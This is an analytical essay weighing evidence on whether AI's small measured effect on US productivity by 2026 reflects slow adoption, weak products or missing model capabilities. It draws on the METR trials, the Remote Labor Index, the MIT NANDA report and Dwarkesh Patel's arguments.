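The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after an adjustment for utilisation. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches the same conclusion with a separate adjustment related to working hours. Labour productivity had grown by roughly 2.5 per cent over the period. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 in July that total factor productivity didn't drive the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and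 was falling in 2026.

Mihov spoke before the stronger third quarter, and the data-centre boom may make total factor productivity look worse for a while. A new data centre counts as capital as soon as a firm installs it, but it may take longer to produce much of value. Even so, these figures offer little support for the claim that AI has already caused a productivity boom.

### The building boom

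AI's clearest effect on the American economy so far has come from spending on it. To estimate that effect, Furman ran a model of the economy, which Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996, with and without the extra spending on data centres and the equipment inside them. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but he estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

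Imports account for almost all of the difference. When an American firm buys $100 of chips from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so GDP stays the same. About 1 percentage point of the extra 1.3 per cent went on imported equipment. The building boom lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, and the boom and the rise in share prices together lowered it by about 0.3.

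Furman deliberately left any productivity benefit out of this calculation. He believes a benefit has begun to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he suggested to 冯 that AI might have added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth since 2019. Productivity grew by around 14 per cent in that time, so on this estimate AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the growth.

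Strong GDP growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that AI is making workers more productive, and a slump would be poor evidence against it. Furman's simulation suggests that if the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year, even though the models would be as useful as before.

Spending on AI has also harmed other parts of the economy. Carollo and colleagues find that it has pushed up prices for things data centres need, such as memory chips, by enough to raise overall inflation. Higher interest rates discourage other investment, and Furman notes that private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent.

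### Is adoption slow at all?

By one well-known comparison, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, although slow adoption is one of the most common explanations for small economic effects. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, also judge that AI has spread faster than computers or the internet had at a similar stage.

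Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people use each technology or for price. A personal computer was a major purchase, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

AI spread quickly because it was cheap to try. Future AI products should be cheap to try too, since most people already own the equipment they need.

The objection about hours is stronger, because productivity depends on hours of use, and people used generative AI for very few of their working hours in 2024. But to show that AI has spread more slowly than the personal computer, Narayanan and Kapoor would also need to know how many hours people spent at their computers in the early 1980s, since home computers may not have been used much either.

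The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that hours of use are a poor measure of how much a technology matters. The average person, for example, spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. The paper also mentions reports that the Trump administration may have used a chatbot to work out its 2025 tariff rates, which the government denies. If it did, a single session helped set the taxes on American imports from most countries.

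On productivity, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument here. But the tariff example, whether or not it is true, shows why counting hours would be the wrong way to measure AI's influence over important decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. So they expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm.

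The AI Futures Project thinks this focuses on the wrong technology. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can paste a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what might be missing. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It expects the most aggressive users to set the pace of adoption, and thinks informal use has mostly bypassed institutions.

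Official figures give some support to the idea that people use AI at work without their employers reporting it. Firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI employed 32 per cent of workers, yet about 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. Even if every employee of those firms used it, some people must have been using it at firms that did not report doing so. The two surveys cover slightly different groups of workers, so the exact gap means little. Barr (2026) also noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that some workers use AI without their managers knowing.

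Informal use of AI may not show up in a survey of firms, but its effects are more likely to show up in productivity statistics. If a lawyer secretly uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and takes on more clients, the law firm's output per hour rises even if the partners don't know why. The weak productivity figures therefore suggest that informal use is still fairly light, or that people are keeping much of the saved time for themselves, either of which is consistent with 76 per cent of doctors having tried AI.

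The number of firms that have reorganised their work appears to be the slowest-moving measure. Executives interviewed for *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) said that companies have paid for AI tools but mostly not worked out what to do next. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved. Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large listed American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Margins could stay flat even if AI were useful to those companies, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, but flat revenue per worker is harder to reconcile with AI being useful.

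Even on this measure, AI may not be slow by historical standards, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If Furman is roughly right that a tenth of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from AI, they did so within four years of ChatGPT's release. But that figure is only an informed guess, and nobody knows how quickly the other firms will follow.

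## Does the evidence that AI underwhelms concern the models or their use?

Much of the best-known evidence concerns how people and firms use AI, but some concerns the models. Four famous disappointments came in 2025. In July, a trial found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. In August, many people found OpenAI's new GPT-5 underwhelming, and a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became famous for the claim that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots fail. In October, AI agents failed nearly every project in a test based on paid freelance work. Each measured something different, and the models involved are now more than a year old.

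### The pilots that failed

The 95 per cent figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that works on AI agents. According to the report, 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of investment. Technology shares fell that month. Fortune (2025) wrote that investors had taken the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which wasn't exactly what the research showed.

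The figure covers only AI tools that a company builds or buys for a particular job. Of the organisations in the study, 60 per cent had looked into such a tool, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had successfully put one into use. Four-fifths therefore had no pilot that could fail. As the podcast host Wiblin (2026) points out, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

The MIT study counted a tool as a success only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The Marketing AI Institute quotes another definition from the study, which required a measured return six months after the pilot. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, notes that the study itself lists this as a limitation, since six months may be too short for complex systems. Large companies in the study took nine months or longer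 to get from a pilot to full use, so a project that was on schedule could have counted as a failure.

The sample was also tiny. Wiblin thinks the percentages come from 52 interviews, which would mean that about ten organisations had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. The true success rate could then plausibly be anywhere from under 10 to around 60 per cent, so Wiblin's "a quarter" is hardly more reliable than the headline. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025) cites Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who observed that the report never explains how it reached 95 per cent. Wiblin adds that all four authors work on AI agents, which the report recommends as the solution.

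The report mostly describes problems with products and firms. Employees at over 90 per cent of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only about 40 per cent of the companies had bought an official subscription. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because it gave better results. The vendor said its tool used the same underlying technology. If so, the tool's worse results came from how the product was built rather than from the model.

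The same lawyer, however, had a complaint about capability. She would not trust ChatGPT with sensitive contracts because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. MIT NANDA concluded that model quality did not seem to explain why most projects failed, yet users ranked it second among the obstacles, behind people's unwillingness to adopt new tools. According to Wiblin, the projects used models from 2024, so this part of the evidence is out of date.

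The later four-country survey of executives better supports the more modest claim that most firms have gained little. But it also concerns adoption and economic impact. An executive who reports no gain from AI may have bought a poor product, trained nobody to use it, or not used it at all.

### The programmers who slowed down

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran its trial of experienced programmers from February to June 2025. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source software projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, according to the follow-up, METR (2026).

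Randomising the tasks was a good design because it compared the same people with and without AI. But the study measured a person, a tool and a model working together. The programmers might have lost time because the model wrote bad code, because the tool was awkward, or because they hadn't yet learned which tasks to give it. We can't tell from the overall result how much each contributed. In Narayanan's scheme this is an uplift study, which tests a product as people use it.

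METR (2025) worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools weren't generally capable or useful. It had recently published other research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings could be true, since a model may be able to complete a self-contained task alone and still be a poor assistant to an expert who knows the code well.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, in which 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The newcomers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference to either group.

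METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than measured, because the programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a programmer has one task like this and nine that take 2 hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the programmer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial would show no time saved.

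This explanation is convincing, but it isn't a measurement. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which would have put some people off anyway, and its first study had shown that programmers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite wrong. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. In its February progress report, METR (2026) concluded that recent models do speed programmers up materially, but that the new data are very weak evidence of how much.

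The improvement can't all be attributed to better models either, because coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among programmers during 2025, and people had more practice with AI by the end of the year. Still, the 19 per cent slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it isn't a fact about AI in general. The leading model now completes 99.4 per cent of the long software-engineering tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, according to Scale Labs. The test doesn't measure how much time a programmer saves, but the score makes inability to write working code a much less likely explanation for a slowdown today.

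### The freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is much more direct evidence about capability. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects that freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork had completed as professional work, including product designs, floor plans, animated adverts, data analysis and web apps. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that the agent passes only if the evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

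When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, presented this as a 97 per cent failure rate on "real remote work". *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported that the best score had risen to about 16 per cent by July 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). It now leads with 51 projects, or 21.25 per cent, one project more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

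Slow adoption by firms can't explain the scores on the Remote Labor Index, because nobody has to approve a budget or retrain staff before an agent can design a ring. Sceptics are therefore right to cite the index as evidence of missing abilities, provided they use the current score and mention that it has risen more than eightfold in about a year.

Some of that rise came from better elicitation. In the first round, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By the July update, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how a second agent also criticised the work before submission. The original 2.5 per cent may therefore have understated what the models of 2025 could do. But better elicitation can't explain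 the whole rise, because Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent under the new arrangements and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent, and Fable 5's larger budget mostly reflected its higher prices.

The agents' failures in the first round were often basic. Nearly half of the failed projects contained amateurish work, and over a third were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early. The newer failures are subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and Fable 5 produced a ring that looked far better than earlier attempts but had crude prongs. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was a rough, untextured shape.

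An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice that, which is one reason the designers still use people. When they tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25 per cent. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An automatically scored test of similar work could therefore correctly show that models are improving but exaggerate how good they are.

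Long projects weren't harder for the agents than short ones. Models can take minutes to do some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A model with an overall score of 21 per cent may therefore do one kind of work well and another not at all, rather than about a fifth of each kind.

The Remote Labor Index is also an unrepresentative sample of the economy. It contains a lot of visual and audio work, which suits current models badly, and leaves out anything that involves talking to the client. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did nearly the opposite, selecting more than 6,000 text-based tasks that language models could plausibly attempt. It collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers and found that AI was improving broadly and continuously. This selection favours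 the models, so the average office job probably falls somewhere between the two samples.

Other recent tests show that the shortfall isn't limited to 3D design. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored 12 per cent on a benchmark of 11 valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design. The GDPx score is weaker evidence of a shortfall because the benchmark was designed to be hard for the best models.

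### The reception of GPT-5

The disappointment with GPT-5 did concern a model, but it was a reaction to a product launch, not a systematic measurement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sometimes said the aim was to make the model easier to use, but AI as Normal Technology argues that the constant hype drowned this out. Narayanan and Kapoor treat GPT-5 as an example of developers shifting their attention from models to products. OpenAI has also sent engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to try to speed up adoption.

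They didn't think the launch should have moved anyone towards their own view, and asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if a single product update changed their minds.

The readers have a partial defence. The main rival to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is *AI 2027*, which requires rapid progress in capability. A disappointing model is evidence against *AI 2027*, so it makes the alternatives somewhat more likely, even if they never predicted one. But one launch was always weak evidence about the pace of progress, and later models have reversed it. GPT-5 passed four of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, while GPT-6 Astra has passed 50. Anyone whose view shifted in August 2025 because progress seemed to be slowing should have shifted back.

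### Sceptics who argue from the models

Some sceptics base their case on defects in language models rather than on disappointing launches or pilots. The most important defects they allege are that the models reason unreliably and don't learn on the job. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is well known for the first argument. MIT NANDA made the second, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a related argument based on how little companies pay for AI.

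The strong form of the claim about reasoning is now wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In November 2026, volunteers in the Lean community used a proof checker to certify Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a system that could only imitate the style of an argument would not have produced that proof.

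A weaker form of the claim still holds. A model that gets one proof right in a hundred attempts is still very useful if a computer can discard the other 99, so success in mathematics shows what models can do but not how often they go wrong. Most work has no such automatic check. On a Scale Labs test of whether agents notice that they lack information and ask for it, GPT-6 Astra scores 65 per cent and the best model about 80 per cent. On Scale Labs' tests of professional reasoning in law and finance, the best scores are around 60 per cent. A firm may reasonably hesitate to give unsupervised work to a system with scores like these.

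The claim about learning also covers two different abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, so models can learn something new within a session. But the lawyer wanted an assistant that would still remember her corrections months later and get better at the job because of them.

The best-known tests of economically useful work don't examine whether models can learn on the job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three of them, including the Remote Labor Index, and points out that their tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a whole job. An agent could pass all 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and remember nothing from one to the next. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute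 the claim that models can't learn on the job, which remains one of sceptics' better arguments.

### What follows for dangerous capabilities

None of the four exhibits tested a dangerous capability, and general competence is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra fails about four-fifths of the freelance projects, but it scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Anyone judging it by the freelance result alone would have badly underestimated its ability to attack software.

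Low general scores may be somewhat reassuring about harms that would require a model to do many kinds of work without help, which might include running a long criminal operation. They are less reassuring if a person can do the parts that the model can't. The table sorts the exhibits and the executives' survey on this basis.

| Exhibit | What it measured | Stage | What it implies about general capability | What it implies about a specific dangerous capability |
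|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA report, 2025 | Whether specialised AI tools had a noticeable effect on productivity or profit | Mainly products and adoption | Little. Users complained that models from 2024 didn't retain feedback. | Nothing. A tool that suits a company badly may contain a model that is good at hacking. |
| Four-country survey of executives, 2025–26 | Use of AI and its perceived effects over three years | Adoption and economic impact | Little, because many firms hardly used AI | Nothing |
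| METR trial, early 2025 | Time experienced programmers took with and without AI | Model, product and user skill together | The tools of the time didn't help these experts on their own projects. | Very little. It tested assistance with ordinary programming. |
| METR follow-up, from August 2025 | The same, with newer tools | Model, product and user skill together | AI probably saved time, but nobody knows how much. | A weak sign that AI might also save skilled attackers time |
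| Remote Labor Index, 2025–26 | Share of freelance projects that agents complete to a professional standard | Capability | Models still fail most of these projects but are improving quickly. | Little about any single ability, and mild reassurance about harms that need many skills at once |
| Reception of GPT-5, August 2025 | Reactions to one launch, compared with the hype | Capability, judged informally | One model fell short of high expectations, and later models are far better. | Nothing, without a test of the ability itself |

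## Is slow adoption an excuse for missing capabilities?

Blaming slow adoption for AI's weak economic effects assumes that firms would be slow to adopt even a very capable model. Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that they wouldn't be. He called slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that can't do most of the work firms pay for. If he is right, much of the evidence about adoption is evidence about the models' capabilities.

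### The argument from hiring

Patel's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Firms hire strangers all the time, even though employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive.
2. A model as able as a skilled office worker would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the firm could start more copies without any further risk.
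3. Firms would therefore adopt such a model quickly. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year between them, so firms would spend trillions on it.
4. AI developers earn nowhere near that much.
5. So the models must be far less capable than office workers.

Patel makes an exception for programming, where he accepts that AI already provides a lot of value.

Patel put the shortfall in revenue at four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, which is too high. OpenAI's annual revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026). Ten thousand times that is $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The $20 trillion of wages is about a thousand times OpenAI's revenue, and the gap shrinks if we add other developers' revenue. But a gap of several hundredfold would support his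 argument almost as well.

Patel thinks the main missing capability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said she had recently been checking slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes people valuable. The biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, and next month she will have another small task peculiar to the lab. Nobody is going to build a training programme for each of these tasks, but a person can learn them from a colleague's comments.

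Patel also notes that AI developers pay other companies to build environments where models practice using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. If developers expected models to learn these skills on the job soon, he argues, this training would be pointless. One reply is that teaching a model Excel once is more efficient than having every customer teach it. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge specific to one company.

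A developer might expect models to be able to learn on the job in three years and still teach them Excel now, because it wants to sell them in the meantime.

### Skilled immigrants

Patel supports the argument with a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes answers the claim that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy by pointing to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants, who integrate immediately. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever those immigrants do.

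In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes (2025) uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do the kinds of things ambitious adults can do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. His *Foom & Doom 1* contrasts three views of how such a system would enter a new industry. Economists expect people to adapt the AI to the industry, many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it, and Byrnes expects that nobody will have to. He writes that there are 8 billion copies of basically one human brain design, and that a copy that wants to do industrial design can just figure it out.

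Research on immigration partly supports the comparison. *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance* reports that highly skilled immigrants have better job prospects and integrate better than less skilled ones. But "immediately" is too strong, because a surgeon who moves abroad usually has to satisfy a regulator before operating, however good they are. An immigrant can also hold a licence, sign a contract and be liable for mistakes, which an AI currently can't. The comparison therefore works best for jobs that don't require a licence, though these include a lot of office work.

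A bigger limitation is that Byrnes is talking about AGI, which he says doesn't exist yet. He expects a current language model would "crash and burn" if asked to found a company and run it for years. Applied to today's models, his comparison shows that they aren't AGI, which people who blame slow diffusion can accept. It doesn't show how much more useful today's models would be if firms adopted them faster.

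If a model can do 70 per cent of a claims handler's job, an insurance company can't just give it the job, because nobody would do the other 30 per cent. The insurer has to redesign the work so that fewer handlers do only the tasks the model can't, which means new procedures, new software and probably disputes over pay. A model that could do the whole job would require much less reorganisation.

The delay in this example is real, but the insurer faces it only because the model can't yet do the whole job, so Patel and the people he criticises would both be partly right. The example also suggests that adoption could speed up suddenly if models gained the last few abilities a job needs, so slow adoption now is a poor guide to how quickly firms would adopt a better model.

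### OpenAI's capability overhang

OpenAI gives nearly the opposite account in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026), which argues that people use only a small part of what AI can already do. A capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for.

The main evidence is OpenAI's count of the reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working out its answer, used by ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay for the same plan. Heavy users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many as the median user. Each of their messages took almost three times as much reasoning, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber. Even among active users of paid business accounts, 19 per cent had never tried data analysis and 12 per cent had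 never used search.

The gap in AI use between firms is growing. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranked business customers by how much text its models produced for each active user. In January, firms in the top tenth generated 2.6 times as much per user as typical firms, and by June 8.3 times as much. In a given week, about 21 per cent of active users at the top firms used plugins, which connect an AI agent to company data and tools, compared with 9 per cent at typical firms and 95 per cent at OpenAI itself.

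All these firms could buy the same models, so differences between models can't explain much of the gap. OpenAI also found the gap across industries and company sizes, which makes it less likely that the top firms are all software companies. This is decent evidence that something besides the model determines how much a firm uses AI.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation. If customers' habits are the main obstacle, the remedy is to buy more AI and learn to use it, and the January report promotes OpenAI's programmes for governments, including training, certificates and help for start-ups. That same month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a stock-market flotation was "a question of when", Estrada reported, and investors would presumably rather hear that customers are slow to adopt the product than that it lacks capabilities.

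The figures may still be accurate, but they measure usage rather than value. Friar said the heaviest users used seven times "the amount of intelligence", but OpenAI had counted tokens. A model can generate thousands of tokens and still get the answer wrong. A firm whose agent rewrites the same file five times will rank above one whose agent gets it right the first time.

Heavy use by some people also doesn't show that everyone else is missing out. A carpenter uses a saw far more than most people who own one, but most of them have no reason to use it more. OpenAI found that average use of reasoning among Plus subscribers was highest in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, ahead of many richer countries. It suggests that because $20 a month is a bigger share of income in poorer countries, the people who pay it there may be unusually keen. The ranking may therefore depend more on who subscribes than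 on how well a country uses AI.

OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would probably use more features and save more time anyway. Better evidence would come from giving randomly chosen typical users the training and tools of heavy users and measuring whether they got more done.

### A weak product

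In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) argues that talk of a gap between what models can do and what people do with them is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning a product that most people want to use every day. Only 5 per cent of ChatGPT users paid for it, and 80 per cent sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025.

Evans goes too far in concluding from this that most people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. A thousand messages a year is nearly three a day, so someone who sends slightly fewer could still use it daily. The low share of paying users is better evidence that most people don't find it essential.

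His explanation differs from both Patel's and OpenAI's. Someone who can't think of anything to ask a chatbot today may still not think of anything after the model improves, and a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need "no matter how good the model is". If so, neither better models nor training courses will do much for adoption. Someone has to invent a better product, perhaps one in which the user never sees a chat box.

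Evans therefore only partly supports Patel's view. Both think that OpenAI is making excuses, but Evans blames the product, while Patel blames the model.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Patel's essay contains a useful idea for a test, though he applies it only to robots. With very little training, people can do useful work with existing robots by remote control. So he concludes that the hardware is good enough and that robots mainly lack a mind that learns as people do.

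A firm could make the same swap in an office by giving a skilled person the model's instructions, files and permissions, and only a chat window to work through. If the person also achieved little, the problem would be how the firm had set up the work, but if the person did well where the model had failed, the model would lack a capability the work requires. The Remote Labor Index comes close to this test because agents work from the freelancers' briefs and files, and their low scores support Patel's view.

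Another approach is to look at places with few barriers to adoption, such as AI developers, where staff know the models well and managers want them to use AI. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26 per cent by August, according to figures quoted by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Reluctant managers or slow procurement can't plausibly explain the February figure, so the models probably weren't good enough, or staff hadn't yet learned how to delegate to them.

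But this work involves a lot of programming, the field that Patel exempts from his argument. It would be more informative to know how much the lawyers, accountants and recruiters at AI developers rely on their employers' models. If even they use AI only to draft emails, missing capabilities probably explain slow adoption elsewhere.

New firms would be another test, because they have no old habits to change. If models could do most office work, someone should be able to start a marketing agency with a tenth of the usual staff and undercut everyone else. Such an agency would be the kind of aggressive adopter the AI Futures Project has in mind. A lack of such agencies would be evidence that models can't do most office work, but only after a few years, since a new firm also has to win customers' trust.

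The best evidence for slow adoption would be an old model that became more valuable without improving. Suppose an accountancy firm used the same unchanged model for three years, and the time it saved rose from 2 per cent in the first year to 8 per cent in the third. The extra saving must have come from people learning to use the model and from better procedures or software around it.

This is hard to observe because real firms rarely keep a model that long. OpenAI reports that weekly users of its coding agent, Codex, in legal work grew 108-fold after February, compared with fivefold in engineering. Codex already existed in February, so the growth looks like diffusion. But OpenAI's models also improved in those months, and the 108-fold increase may only mean that hardly any lawyers used Codex before.

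Patel sometimes makes an argument that no such test could challenge. He writes that developers' failure to earn trillions shows that his earlier definition of AGI was too narrow. If low revenue always means that some ability is missing, nothing could count as evidence of slow adoption. But he does make one prediction that could turn out wrong. He expects that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on learning from experience and models will generate hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but they won't have automated all knowledge work.

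### Patel's change of mind

Patel changed his forecast within a year. In December 2025 he expected AGI "in the next decade or two" and thought human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years. On 13 November 2026 he wrote that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) maintained that current models were still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

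He did change his view of how the missing abilities might arrive. In 2025 he considered the idea that developers would first build an AI researcher, which would then work out how to make AI learn as people do. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve that problem. Then AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, although he accepts there is little evidence that models can ask powerful new questions in mathematics.

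He now thinks that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because much of it consists of trying ideas and measuring whether they work. Discoveries in AI also tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for images. A model that is good only at AI research might therefore produce models with much broader abilities.

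Others accept that AI will excel at some narrow tasks but doubt that this will lead to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert expects that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering the computer systems that train AI, but doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

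Patel's two positions are compatible. Low revenue can show that models lack broad abilities today without showing how long that will last. But he no longer treats his 2025 argument as a reason to expect slow progress, which matters for anyone who accepted it as one.

### Revenue tests breadth

The job of Patel's video editor shows why a very capable model can still bring in little revenue. The editor has to choose the best moments, get the timing right, keep track of files and remember what Patel disliked last week. If a model can do everything except remember, Patel still has to employ someone, so he pays the editor a salary and the AI developer only a subscription fee.

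So revenue from replacing workers depends on whether a model can do nearly everything in a job. Patel adds that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work, so a model that matched the median worker would be worth less than people might expect. He infers from low revenue that models lack the necessary breadth, which is reasonable, but firms' delays in adopting them make this less certain than he suggests.

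Low revenue doesn't show that a model lacks an extreme ability in one field. The prize for solving the Navier-Stokes problem is about 1/20,000 of OpenAI's annual revenue in 2025, so a model could win it without noticeably changing the company's accounts.

### How far flat productivity should move us

A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from weak economic figures. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that models can or can't do most office jobs, and then sees that productivity growth is flat, meaning no faster than before. Bayes' rule tells them how to update:

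new odds = old odds × (probability of flat productivity if models can't ÷ probability if they can)

Suppose we start with a 50 per cent chance that models can't do most office jobs. If they can't, flat productivity is very likely, say 0.95. If they can, it's still likely at first, say 0.80, because of bottlenecks and the time firms take to reorganise. Seeing flat productivity then multiplies the odds that models can't do the jobs by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the chance from 50 to 54 per cent.

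After ten years of flat productivity, the excuse of slow adoption would be much weaker. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20, the chance that models can't do the jobs rises to 82 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, as are the others in this table:

| Evidence | Ability in doubt | Probability if models lack it | Probability if models have it | Chance that models lack it, starting from 50% |
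|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat productivity now | Doing most office jobs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Flat productivity now, if firms adopt as fast as Patel expects | Doing most office jobs | 0.95 | 0.30 | 76% |
| Flat productivity after ten years | Doing most office jobs | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Flat productivity now | Finding severe software flaws | 0.95 | 0.94 | 50.3% |

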